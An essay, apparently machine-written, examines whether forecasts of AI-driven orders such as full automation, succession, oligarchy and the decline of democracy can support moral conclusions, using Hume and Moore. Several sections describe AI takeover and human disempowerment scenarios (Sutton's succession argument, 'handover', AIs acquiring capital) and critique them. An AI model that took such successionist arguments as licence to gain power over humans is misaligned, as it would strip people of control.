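# Whether predicted technological endpoints can justify moral conclusions about AI

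## What does it mean to draw a moral conclusion from a predicted endpoint?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast the kind of society the technology will produce, as well as what machines will be able to do. Some expect full automation, in which machines can do virtually every job more cheaply than people. Others expect rule by the owners of capital, central planning, or succession, in which power and resources pass from humans to AI systems or to AI-augmented humans. Each of these is a predicted endpoint, meaning a lasting economic or political order that forecasters expect a technology to bring about.

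An endpoint argument moves from a predicted endpoint to a conclusion about what is good, right or permitted. Several philosophers argued this way in the late nineteenth century, when they tried to infer how people should act from the direction of biological evolution. Their critics developed some of the best tools for assessing endpoint arguments.

Take a short example: "AI will automate all work, so we should welcome it." Written out, it has one premise and one conclusion.

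1. AI will automate all work.
2. Therefore, people should welcome the automation of all work.

Line 1 is a forecast and contains no claim about value. Line 2 does contain one, and nothing above it explains where it came from. The bluntest repair is to add a general rule:

1. AI will automate all work.
2. People should welcome whatever is going to happen.
3. Therefore, people should welcome the automation of all work.

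This version is valid, but few readers will accept the new line 2, which would also have them welcome next winter's deaths from influenza. A more sensible repair looks like this:

1. AI will automate all work.
2. Automating all work will leave people better off.
3. People should welcome what leaves them better off.
4. Therefore, people should welcome the automation of all work.

That is a much better argument. But line 2 now needs its own evidence about who will own the machines and how people without jobs will live, which the forecast in line 1 doesn't provide. The argument also no longer depends on automation being certain, because lines 2 and 3, if true, support automation just as strongly when it is merely possible. A bridge premise is the value claim that someone must add to a forecast before a moral conclusion follows. Most disagreement about endpoint arguments is about which bridge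 premise the author relies on and whether it is true.

### The is-ought gap and the open question

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic complaint about missing premises of this kind in "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that writers on morality begin with claims about what "is", concerning God or human affairs, and then move without notice to claims about what "ought" to be. The change is easy to miss, but Hume thought it "of the last consequence". He argued that because "ought" expresses a new relation, writers must explain why it follows from premises that do not contain it. Philosophers now use the term "is-ought gap" for the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. The principle also applies to forecasts, since a claim about what will be is still a claim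 about how things stand, only at a later date.

Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), traces the gap between is and ought to a commonplace of eighteenth-century logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain matter absent from its premises. On this reading, the gap is not peculiar to ethics. As Pigden notes in a longer paper of the same name, no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention hedgehogs.

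A defender of endpoint arguments might answer that the missing premise is only a definition. Pigden points out that "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" also fails as a matter of pure logic, yet nobody objects, because the meaning of "bachelor" supplies the missing premise. The defender could say that "good" similarly means "more advanced" or "what history is tending towards", so the moral conclusion follows from the forecast and the definition alone.

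The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) tried to rebut this reply in "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. His open question argument is that whatever definition of "good" anyone offers, a person can still sensibly ask whether the thing that fits it is good. Moore's example is the proposal that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. If the word meant that, then asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind. The argument applies directly to forecasts, because a person fully convinced that full automation is coming can still sensibly wonder whether it will be good, which would make no sense if "good" meant "coming".

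Hume's point is about inference and Moore's is about meaning, so one can accept Hume's and reject Moore's. Pigden argues that Hume himself was in this position, since Hume defined virtue by the approval it receives from a spectator, which is the sort of definition Moore thought impossible.

Moore's argument is also the more disputed of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005, revised 2025) reports no consensus on its merits. One objection is that it begs the question, because someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. Another objection, influential since the 1970s, is that words with different meanings can refer to the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that water is H2O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though the words for them differ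 in meaning. Defenders of Moore reply that "water" means whatever explains the behavior of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves chemists to discover what that is, while the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar for science to discover.

This dispute does little to support an endpoint argument, however it is resolved. Chemistry showed that water is H2O. Someone who wants to use that comparison needs a similar argument that being good and being about to prevail are the same property, and even a well-supported forecast doesn't provide one.

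Some philosophers deny that there is a gap between "is" and "ought". Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, began with the fact that Jones utters the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Under ordinary conditions (Jones is serious, awake and speaking English), Jones has thereby promised. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Searle held that the only premises he had to add were facts, definitions and remarks about English usage.

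Pigden discusses two replies. Judith and James Thomson objected that "other things being equal" hides a moral judgment, namely that nothing cancels or outweighs the promise. Pigden thinks this objection answers the example but doesn't defeat the argument, because a conditional duty is still a moral conclusion. He gives more weight to R. M. Hare's criticism that Jones ought to pay only *according to the rules of promising*, much as a chess player in check ought to get out of it according to the rules of chess. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to live by those rules.

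I would be a mistake to think that endpoint arguments stand or fall with this debate.

Even if Searle's derivation of an "ought" from an "is" succeeds, it does little to support moral arguments from predicted endpoints. It depends on Jones making a promise, which people count as taking on a duty, and nobody takes on a duty by being the subject of a forecast.

Pigden (2025), a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, retells a puzzle that Arthur Prior published in 1960 challenging Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". From the fact that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they commonly drink tea or someone ought to shoot all New Zealanders. If that either-or statement is moral, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it is not moral, then combining it with the non-moral premise that the English do *not* commonly drink tea entails that someone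 ought to shoot all New Zealanders, which is also an "ought" from an "is". The usual reply is that the "ought" in the first inference is irrelevant to its validity, since the inference would still be valid if the "ought" claim were replaced with the claim that all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Russell's 2023 book proves a version of Hume's claim that such puzzles do not refute. It uses the same method to prove that no substantive claim about the future follows from claims only about the past and present.

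An endpoint argument therefore needs two extra premises, one to get from the history of technology to a forecast and another to get from the forecast to a moral conclusion. Neither requirement justifies general skepticism about forecasts or morality. As Pigden observes, claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past alone, yet nobody concludes from this that they cannot be true, and the is-ought gap gives no better reason to think that moral claims cannot be true.

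### An early complaint about AI

Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, applied this complaint to AI in 2019. Hill's *The Artificialistic Fallacy* is named for the reasoning that "AI systems are progress, and so they are good." This reasoning sometimes takes two steps, first that whatever shows progress is inevitable, and then that the inevitable is justified. Hill had recently heard candidates for academic jobs in computer science present their work as technical progress and therefore as a clear social good.

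Hill accepts that people may derive their morality from nature or from technology, but they must adopt that as a premise. Hill also finds no fallacy in a developer simply believing that AI will benefit society, though the belief may be false. The evidence that others do commit the fallacy is limited. Hill concedes that direct statements of it are hard to find. Hill's indirect example is a software company's declared goal of helping computation reach its full potential, but the company could just as well be describing its business. The stronger observation is that institutes for AI ethics discuss how to refine a system far more readily than whether to reject it.

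The technologies the essay discusses are also early ones. It covers document scanners and tools that predict reoffending, but not full automation or succession. Later critics have responded to larger claims. In *Technocalvinism*, for instance, Drago argues against total technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed path and carries society along with it, and contends that people can choose which technologies to advance first. Drago objects to the forecast itself, whereas Hill objected to drawing a moral conclusion from it, and an endpoint argument can fail at either step.

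### Four conclusions and their bridge premises

The bridge premise authors need depends on what they are trying to conclude. People draw at least four different conclusions from the same forecast.

- *The order is good.* Bridge premise: if an order is going to come about and last, that makes it good.
- *The coming of the order is evidence that it is good.* Bridge premise: the process that determines which orders come about tends to favor better ones over worse ones.
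- *Those who build it do no wrong.* Bridge premise: it is not wrong to help bring about something that would have come about anyway.
- *People should prepare for it.* Bridge premise: people ought to take reasonable steps to limit the harms and secure the benefits of what is likely to happen.

Moore's main target was the claim that a predicted order is good because it is coming. In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he used Herbert Spencer, the best-known evolutionary philosopher of the day, as his example. Spencer argued at length that certain kinds of conduct were more evolved, then announced that they had gained ethical sanction, without warning readers that the essential step was missing. Karl Popper later used the term "moral futurism" for a close relative of this view, that the right side is the side that will win. This view is easy to confuse with the more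 respectable one that history, judged on its merits, has been progress on the whole. Moore found no fallacy in that conclusion, but he added that it is an independent ethical judgment and does not show that every feature of the later state is an improvement on the earlier.

A more modest argument treats the arrival of an order as *evidence* that it is good. Moore accepted that "more evolved" might regularly accompany "better" and so serve as a sign of it. But we must first work out what is better and then check that the two go together, and by then we have little use for the sign. Whether Hume's point applies here depends on how we read him. On the logical reading, it restricts only deductive proof, so it doesn't rule out this use of evidence. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu argues from a parallel with Hume's treatment of induction that Hume meant to exclude every inference from "is" to "ought".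 On either reading, the bridge premise from arrival to goodness is a substantial claim about a selection process, and it needs evidence about what that process selects for.

The conclusion about builders differs because it does not require the predicted order to be good. An engineer could think succession would be a catastrophe and still reason that a rival laboratory would have built the same system. This is an appeal to replaceability, the claim that an act makes no difference because someone else would have done it. Its bridge premise is about what individuals may do, and someone can reject that premise while agreeing with the engineer about every fact.

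Almost everyone accepts the bridge premise about preparation, which is why people buy flood insurance. It matches the use of evolutionary theory that Moore called "humble" and "ancillary", since people can learn from a forecast what they are able to attain and how. People can agree to prepare for an order without approving of it, and preparing for a bad one may include working to weaken it. An author makes a mistake by persuading readers to plan for full automation and then writing as though they had agreed that it is desirable.

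### Three senses of "inevitable"

Forecasts vary in strength, and the word "inevitable" tends to hide this. In one sense, every event is inevitable. Ludwig von Mises wrote in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that whatever happens was bound to happen under the prevailing conditions, and that a historian who calls an outcome inevitable assumes that no strong enough counteracting factor appeared. A forecaster cannot assume this, because whether such a factor will appear is usually what is in dispute. There are three stronger claims to distinguish.

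An outcome may be certain to happen *at some time*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a claim of this kind. As the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it, humanity will eventually gain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. The conjecture gives no date, and it covers only capabilities, which do not by themselves amount to an economic or political order.

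An outcome may be certain *by a given date*, such as full automation by 2045. This is the claim that matters to someone choosing a career or designing a pension system. It is proved wrong if the date passes without full automation, whereas it is hardly possible to disprove a claim that full automation will happen eventually.

A forecaster may instead claim that an outcome is certain *whatever anyone does*. Neither of the other claims implies this. It may be practically certain that a bakery will open tomorrow because the baker will choose to open it. Similarly, a forecaster might be sure of full automation by 2045 because governments and companies will choose it, while thinking that they could choose otherwise. Only the claim that an outcome is certain whatever anyone does amounts to technological inevitability in the strict sense, which means that physical limits and incentives leave no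 other stable result.

Even the strict claim is ambiguous in two ways. "Anyone" can mean any single actor or everybody together. No single driver can prevent a traffic jam, for example, but all the drivers together could. The timing is also ambiguous, because even if the order will eventually arrive whatever people do, there may be no date by which it must arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that civilization will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", but they allow that bans can delay them.

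The four conclusions require different senses. Preparation requires only a reasonable probability and a rough date. None of the three senses supports the claim that an order is good because it is coming, since Moore's question stays open however certain the forecast is. The defense of the builders requires the strongest sense, in which the outcome, including when the order arrives and in what form, is the same whether or not these particular people act. A developer whose work brings full automation ten years sooner has made a difference to everyone alive in those ten years, even if it would have come eventually.

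## Which orders is AI said to make inevitable, and what is concluded from them?

### Full automation

A developer who says "someone else would have built it anyway" needs a very strong forecast. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, has published one in *The future of AI is already written*. Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, argue roughly as follows.

1. Each technology builds on earlier ones, and societies with the same problems arrive at the same solutions. People therefore discover the order of inventions and do not choose it.
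2. People can turn down a technology that has good substitutes. They can't turn down one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
3. AI offers advantages of that kind, because machines can in principle perform any task. A country that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest.
4. AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that merely helps them.
5. Therefore, machines will eventually do virtually every job.

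Steps 1 and 2 rest on history, including inventions that two people made independently and bans that failed. Step 4 rests mostly on the example of cleaning rooms. If human cleaners get better vacuums, every room still needs a human in it, whereas a thousand robots that clean by themselves can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. The essay extends this reasoning to virtually every job. Cleaning suits the argument because few people mind who cleans a room. Many do mind who looks after their children or plays for their football team, and the essay doesn't discuss jobs like these.

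Barnett and colleagues conclude that the choice between building AI tools and building AI workers is a false one. They argue that a company can either "hasten this technological revolution" or wait for others to start it. They never say outright that building is therefore permissible, but their argument comes close to defending the builders, because if they are right, a company that abstains would change only when the outcome arrives and who brings it about.

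The authors acknowledge that someone could accept the whole forecast and still want to delay full automation, so that human labor stays relevant for as long as possible. They respond in a short closing section, about a tenth of the essay, headed "Full automation is desirable". There they predict material abundance, cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people, an unprecedented age of invention, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They conclude that the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs", so it is better to speed up than to slow down.

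This separate argument has the right structure. Its bridge premise is that people should bring about what does much more good than harm, which many readers will accept. But the essay offers little support for the claim that full automation will meet that standard. The section doesn't list the harms that the benefits are supposed to outweigh, or explain who will own the machines and how people without wages will share in the abundance. The other nine-tenths of the essay, on inevitability, add nothing to the case for welcoming full automation.

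The last lines run the two arguments together. The authors write that little can stop the march towards full automation, and then add, "We should be glad." A fair reader will take the medical cures as the reason to be glad, but a hurried reader could easily think the reason is that little can stop automation.

### Succession

Humans could stay in charge under full automation, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton expects that they won't. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. He set out a four-part argument for succession in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

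1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The first premise, that humanity is not united, matters because a united humanity might decide to stop before superintelligence. But this premise describes present-day politics, and Sutton needs it to stay true until the other three steps have happened.

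The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Sutton doesn't defend in the interview because Patel accepts all four. It isn't obviously true among humans, since the cleverest people often work for someone else. Perhaps Sutton has in mind a much larger gap in intelligence, like the one between humans and other animals. That would make the premise more plausible, although no other species designed humans, as humans are designing AI.

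None of the four premises is about value, and Sutton doesn't claim otherwise in the interview. He says succession could bring good outcomes, "less good outcomes" and bad ones. He then encourages people to think positively about it, for reasons that don't depend on its being inevitable. He argues that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed things. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how their intelligence works, whereas designers who understand an intelligence can change it. Sutton thinks people should be proud of their part in this.

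Sutton suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world now, and that someone who thinks the present is "pretty bad", as he does, will be more open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. By the end, Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that change should be voluntary.

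The last wish, that succession be voluntary, is hard to reconcile with the forecast. "Voluntary" normally means that people can refuse, but if succession will happen whatever anyone does, those who refuse it will get it anyway. They might still have a say in how it happens, or how fast.

In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton writes that one can see AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly. Here he leaves out the bad outcomes and bases the attitude directly on the forecast.

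The bridge premise could be that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, but that would imply that we should welcome influenza. A more charitable reading focuses on the phrase "next big step in the development of the universe" and takes the premise to be that people should embrace the universe's next stage of development. This is Spencer's view on a larger scale, and Moore's question also applies to it, since someone can agree that designed minds come after living ones and still wonder whether that will be an improvement. Sutton's own remarks to Patel make the question more pressing. If some forms of succession would be bad, the fact that something is a form of succession isn't enough reason to embrace it.

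One sentence of an abstract is limited evidence, but Sutton has made a similar claim elsewhere. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, a National University of Singapore report on another of his appearances, he called AI the "inevitable next step" and expected an "unalloyed good" for the world.

Others go further and hold that resisting succession is wrong. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of an AI successionist as someone who thinks AI is humanity's rightful heir. Successionists argue that because AIs could become our moral superiors, it is wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. This argument doesn't depend on inevitability, because its premise that lesser beings should make way for better ones would apply equally to an AI that humanity could easily decide not to build.

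Torres, who opposes all of this, objects that the label hides a second group, who reject succession by AI but want transformed versions of themselves to replace biological humans. Sutton's conclusion covers both futures, since it allows power to pass either to AI or to augmented humans. This makes the forecast more likely to come true but less useful as a basis for approval, since each group Torres describes wants only one of these futures.

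Some people expect humans to lose control to AI but don't welcome it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a "hopefully benevolent" AI to rule humanity permanently, which people in San Francisco call "handover". "It's not my preferred outcome", the employee said, but he thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other option once it arrived. He was resigned to something very like Sutton's forecast, which shows that someone can believe the forecast without taking pride in it, though one remark to one writer can't tell us how common this attitude is.

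### Planning and socialism

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in his 2018 essay *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* that there are two possible outcomes, and that who owns the AI will decide between them. The title, however, sounds like an unconditional prediction.

Feng's argument starts from the premise that robots will inevitably displace most workers. In Feng's view, a market economy can function, though unequally, while industry provides jobs for most people, but not when industry produces only joblessness. If AI remains in private hands, a few data billionaires will "inexorably" collect the wealth that the robots create. Feng's alternative is for the state to take over AI. Planned economies used to fail because planners couldn't match the information that market prices carry. Feng suggests that AI could do better by processing huge amounts of data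 and correcting itself through constant feedback, so that "a planned economy that actually works could at last be achievable."

So the state should nationalize AI, and private companies should not own the most advanced systems. If that happens, "we should celebrate, not fear" the arrival of AI, because it will free most people from drudgery and create enough wealth to support everyone.

Despite what his title suggests, Feng approves of the planned economy because he thinks it will provide security, leisure and a fair distribution of wealth, not because it is coming. His own reasoning implies that it might not come, since otherwise he would have no need to call for nationalization or to warn of a new age of "satanic mills" without it. He uses inevitability to rule out carrying on as before, which leaves the reader to choose between the billionaires and the state.

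Michael Timothy Bennett and Sean Welsh reject that choice in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*. They agree that rule by AI oligarchs is unattractive, but point out that the unregulated capitalism Feng describes disappeared long ago. British government spending has grown from less than a tenth of national income in the nineteenth century to about a third today, and half of that spending goes on health, education and welfare. Governments also already have ways to deal with monopolies and harmful products. This is a good reply to the claim that there are only two options, but it is less clear that it answers Feng's worry about unemployment. Most welfare states rely heavily on taxing wages, and Feng is describing a world in which most people don't earn any.

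Bennett and Welsh also doubt that AI can make central planning work. Markets correct errors because dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, and elections correct policies in a similar way. A single planner loses both kinds of correction, and even an ideal planner would do worse at particular tasks than many specialized agents adapting to local conditions. If Bennett and Welsh are right, a better AI doesn't help Feng's argument much, because the same AI would do more good if used by many independent decision-makers.

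Feng could accept this and keep most of what he wants, because an economy can have socialist ownership without a central plan. A footnote in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay on inequality by Trammell and Patel, describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital while AI entrepreneurs compete, experiment with new products and respond to local prices. Citizens receive cash and decide what to consume. Feng's essay treats nationalization and planning as one package, but it gives separate reasons for each, and the reasons for nationalization would still hold if planning failed.

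Western left-wing writers have also argued for full automation, and the best-known of them present it as something to fight for. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made it a political demand, which would have little point if it were going to happen regardless. They also demanded a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) argued that new technologies are making energy, labor and resources so cheap that an economy built on scarcity will stop making sense, but that turning this into shared luxury takes politics. Both books favor full automation, as Mechanize does, but their argument is almost entirely different because their approval depends on what comes with it. Paul Mason's *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism* is similarly cautious, and its subtitle suggests only that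 Marx "might be proved right after all" if machines do all the work.

### Rule by the owners of capital

Feng wants the state to prevent an oligarchy that several other writers expect by default. The blogger L Rudolf L (2024) explains this expectation most fully in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, also published as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and "capital" here includes factories and data centers as well as the money to buy them.

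The argument starts from the fact that talent is currently hard to buy, even for the rich. It is scarce and difficult to recognize, and the most gifted people often care about something other than pay. Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat him to powered flight. AI that replaces labor removes this obstacle, because anyone with enough computer chips can make copies of a brilliant AI researcher, and the copies won't resist direction to protect an artistic vision of their own. Money will then buy results more reliably than it ever has.

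Everyone else loses their leverage at the same moment. States came to care about their citizens partly for moral reasons, but also because a strong state needed educated workers and prosperous consumers, and because workers could strike. An AI-run economy doesn't need the workers or their cooperation. L Rudolf L expects governments to pay some kind of basic income, so poverty isn't the main concern. But the ways outsiders used to rise, such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery, mostly close. Large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. Whoever has capital when the change comes therefore keeps the advantage permanently.

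L Rudolf L says that in the best case the result resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. In a worse case there is a permanent aristocracy, and in the worst case humanity dies out. He thinks even the best case should inspire some "existential horror". He hopes no one who reads the essay will take a job in finance, and he advises readers to do something ambitious while it is still possible and to keep society open to change.

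L Rudolf L dislikes the order forecast here, and the conclusion is about preparing for it. "By default" means that the order will arrive unless people do something about it, which L Rudolf L wants them to do, so the forecast doesn't claim that the order is inevitable.

Trammell and Patel use economics to reach a similar conclusion. Suppose the owners of capital earn 5 percent on $100 million, or $5 million a year, and save until they have $200 million. If workers are still needed to use the new machines, each additional machine is less useful than the last, since a third hammer doesn't help much when you have two hands. The return might fall to 2 percent, and then the owners' income would drop to $4 million while wages rose. Accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself in this way, and Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say otherwise. But if robots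 can use the hammers, the return might barely fall, and the owners' income would nearly double. Eventually almost all income would go to the owners of capital.

Capital ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is about 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth, and probably well above 0.9 for ownership of public company shares. The highest figure on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

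In practice, the rich save more and have access to better investments, and small differences in growth compound. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 and 8 percent a year, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century. Wages have given people without capital a way to catch up, but under full automation they no longer would.

This part of the argument doesn't require machines to do every job. It can hold even if human athletes and musicians keep working, as long as buyers see machine-made alternatives to most things as reasonably good substitutes and don't shift their spending to the human versions. The objection about childcare and football is therefore weaker against this economic forecast than against Mechanize's.

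The authors say the unequal outcome depends on policy. They think a steeply progressive international tax on capital could prevent the spiral, although owners would have strong reasons to move their capital to any country that refused to join. They don't say that the outcome would be good or that anyone should accept it. They also decline to say how equal the best distribution would be, and claim only that it may not come about by itself.

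Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered L Rudolf L with eight ways the forecast could fail. AI might kill everyone, or a benevolent superintelligence might abolish the differences between rich and poor. People might scatter across the galaxy and rarely meet anyone of a different wealth level. In the scenario he calls "pretty likely", voters who put up with billionaires because capitalism needs them are less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and tax them until large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy.

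Alexander admits that much of this is unprovable science fiction. This matters because his opponent claims that rule by capital is the default outcome, not that it is certain. A few plausible alternatives would refute a claim of certainty, but to refute a claim about the default, Alexander needs the alternatives to be likely. The best candidate is the tax on plutocrats, which assumes that voters will still be able to impose one.

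Alexander later became more dismissive. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited abundance, and says ordinary people would be fine even there. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now, and he notes that Americans already redistribute far more than that. This is a good reason for a comfortable software engineer not to panic about money, but it doesn't answer L Rudolf L, who had already granted that people would probably be comfortable and was worried about who would have power. Alexander agrees that oligarchy is a serious concern and thinks the proper response is to fight it.

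A deeper objection is that humans may not keep the capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) says people could live as a rentier class, collecting income from an AI economy to which they contribute almost nothing. He thinks this is perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't expect it by default in a competitive AI economy. According to a reader who summarized the argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, rapid change will create new kinds of capital that AIs will understand better than human investors do. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz says their forecast assumes that humans will remain the main holders of capital, invest sensibly while surrounded by more capable minds, and have their property rights respected indefinitely, at any scale.

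Someone who finds Sutton's fourth premise convincing should find these assumptions hard to believe, because if the most intelligent things end up with the resources, legally owning shares won't let humans keep them.

### The end of democracy

Alexander's voters can tax the plutocrats only if elections still decide who governs, and Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that they may not. As Trammell and Patel present his argument, industrialization spread economic power to a mass of workers who could organize, and political power followed. The argument predicts that when AI takes away these workers' economic power, they will lose their political power too.

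Garfinkel also notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until democracy spread over the last two hundred. Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse, as democracy did in ancient Greece. Garfinkel explains democracy's recent spread by drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that industry made democracy less frightening to elites. Poor voters can divide up a landowner's estate, but they can't easily divide up a car factory, and factory owners benefit from public schools in a way that landowners didn't. Refusing democracy also became more dangerous, because workers lived in cities, served in mass armies and could stop production.

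Automation would reverse each of these changes. Strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force, and machines might put down protests. Public spending on ordinary people would no longer help the economy. Garfinkel is cautious because theories of democratization are hard to confirm, but he thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not. He says people should mourn democracy if it dies, and his argument gives no reason to think that dictatorship would be better if it became more common. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) likewise argues that modern democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not last, and adds that its decline is already visible.

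Trammell and Patel disagree about how hopeless this is. They note that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. Garfinkel accepts much the same fact but draws the opposite lesson, that the rich have more reason to abandon democracy if voters can take their wealth without damaging the economy. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether elites can abandon democracy before voters use it against them.

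Trammell and Patel's other reply is that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may put dangerous weapons within reach of many people, and with some imagination a society might keep enough of this power widely shared to give ordinary people a say. They compare doing this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps you fit. This is the weakest part of their essay. The reader who summarized Beren's argument pointed out that biological weapons threaten humans much more than a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing millions of potential attackers would have strong reason to control them more tightly.

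### Forecasts that exclude one another

Several of these forecasts start with machines becoming cheaper than workers and human labor losing most of its value. From this, Feng predicts a choice between oligarchy and state ownership, L Rudolf L predicts oligarchy, and Sutton predicts a world in which humans without augmentation control neither capital nor the state. These orders can't all last, because the state can't own all the capital while private families own nearly all of it, and humans can't rule through their investments if AIs have acquired them.

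One order could still lead to another. Private owners might rule for thirty years and then lose control to their machines. Oligarchy would then have been a temporary stage, and anyone who had accepted it because they believed it was final would have been mistaken.

Full automation could come with public or private ownership, and with or without human rulers. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that every job will be automated, their prediction leaves open most of what people would want to know about the resulting society.

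| Predicted order | Who would hold power | Conclusion drawn | Cannot last alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation (Barnett and colleagues) | Left open | It is good, because its benefits exceed its costs; companies can only hasten it or wait | An economy that depends on human labor |
| Succession (Patel's interview with Sutton; Sutton) | AIs or augmented humans | People should think positively about it (interview) or embrace it (abstract) | Lasting control by humans without augmentation, whether as voters, officials or investors |
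| Handover (laboratory employee in Teslo) | A benevolent AI | None; he expects it but would prefer something else | Any order in which humans make the final decisions |
| State ownership and planning (Feng) | The state | It is good if it serves everyone, so governments should nationalize AI | Rule by private owners of capital; succession |
| Rule by the owners of capital (L Rudolf L; Trammell and Patel) | The richest humans and their heirs | People should prepare for it, and can still limit it | State ownership of capital; succession by AIs |
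| Decline of democracy (Garfinkel; von Knebel) | Elites who don't answer to voters | Garfinkel expects it and would mourn it | Redistribution that voters can enforce |

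## How strong is the case that technology fixes the outcome?

Anyone who predicts that AI will end in oligarchy, socialism or rule by machines is claiming both that the machines will exist and that every society with them will end up organized in the same way. A person can be nearly sure of the first claim and have no idea whether the second is true. Technological determinism covers both, but the evidence for the first is much better, and nearly all the history in Mechanize's essay concerns it.

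### Inventions that arrive twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminum, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

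Barnett and colleagues offer these cases as typical. They quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The natural explanation is that an invention becomes easy to find once its ingredients are available. For example, the world would still have had cheap aluminum if Hall had died in 1885.

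In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner used simultaneous invention to argue that technology develops in a largely fixed sequence. He added two other reasons. People can't build what they don't understand, so nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. They also need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful one until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner thought these arguments made a fixed sequence plausible, but said they were far from proof.

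Recent AI fits the pattern. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

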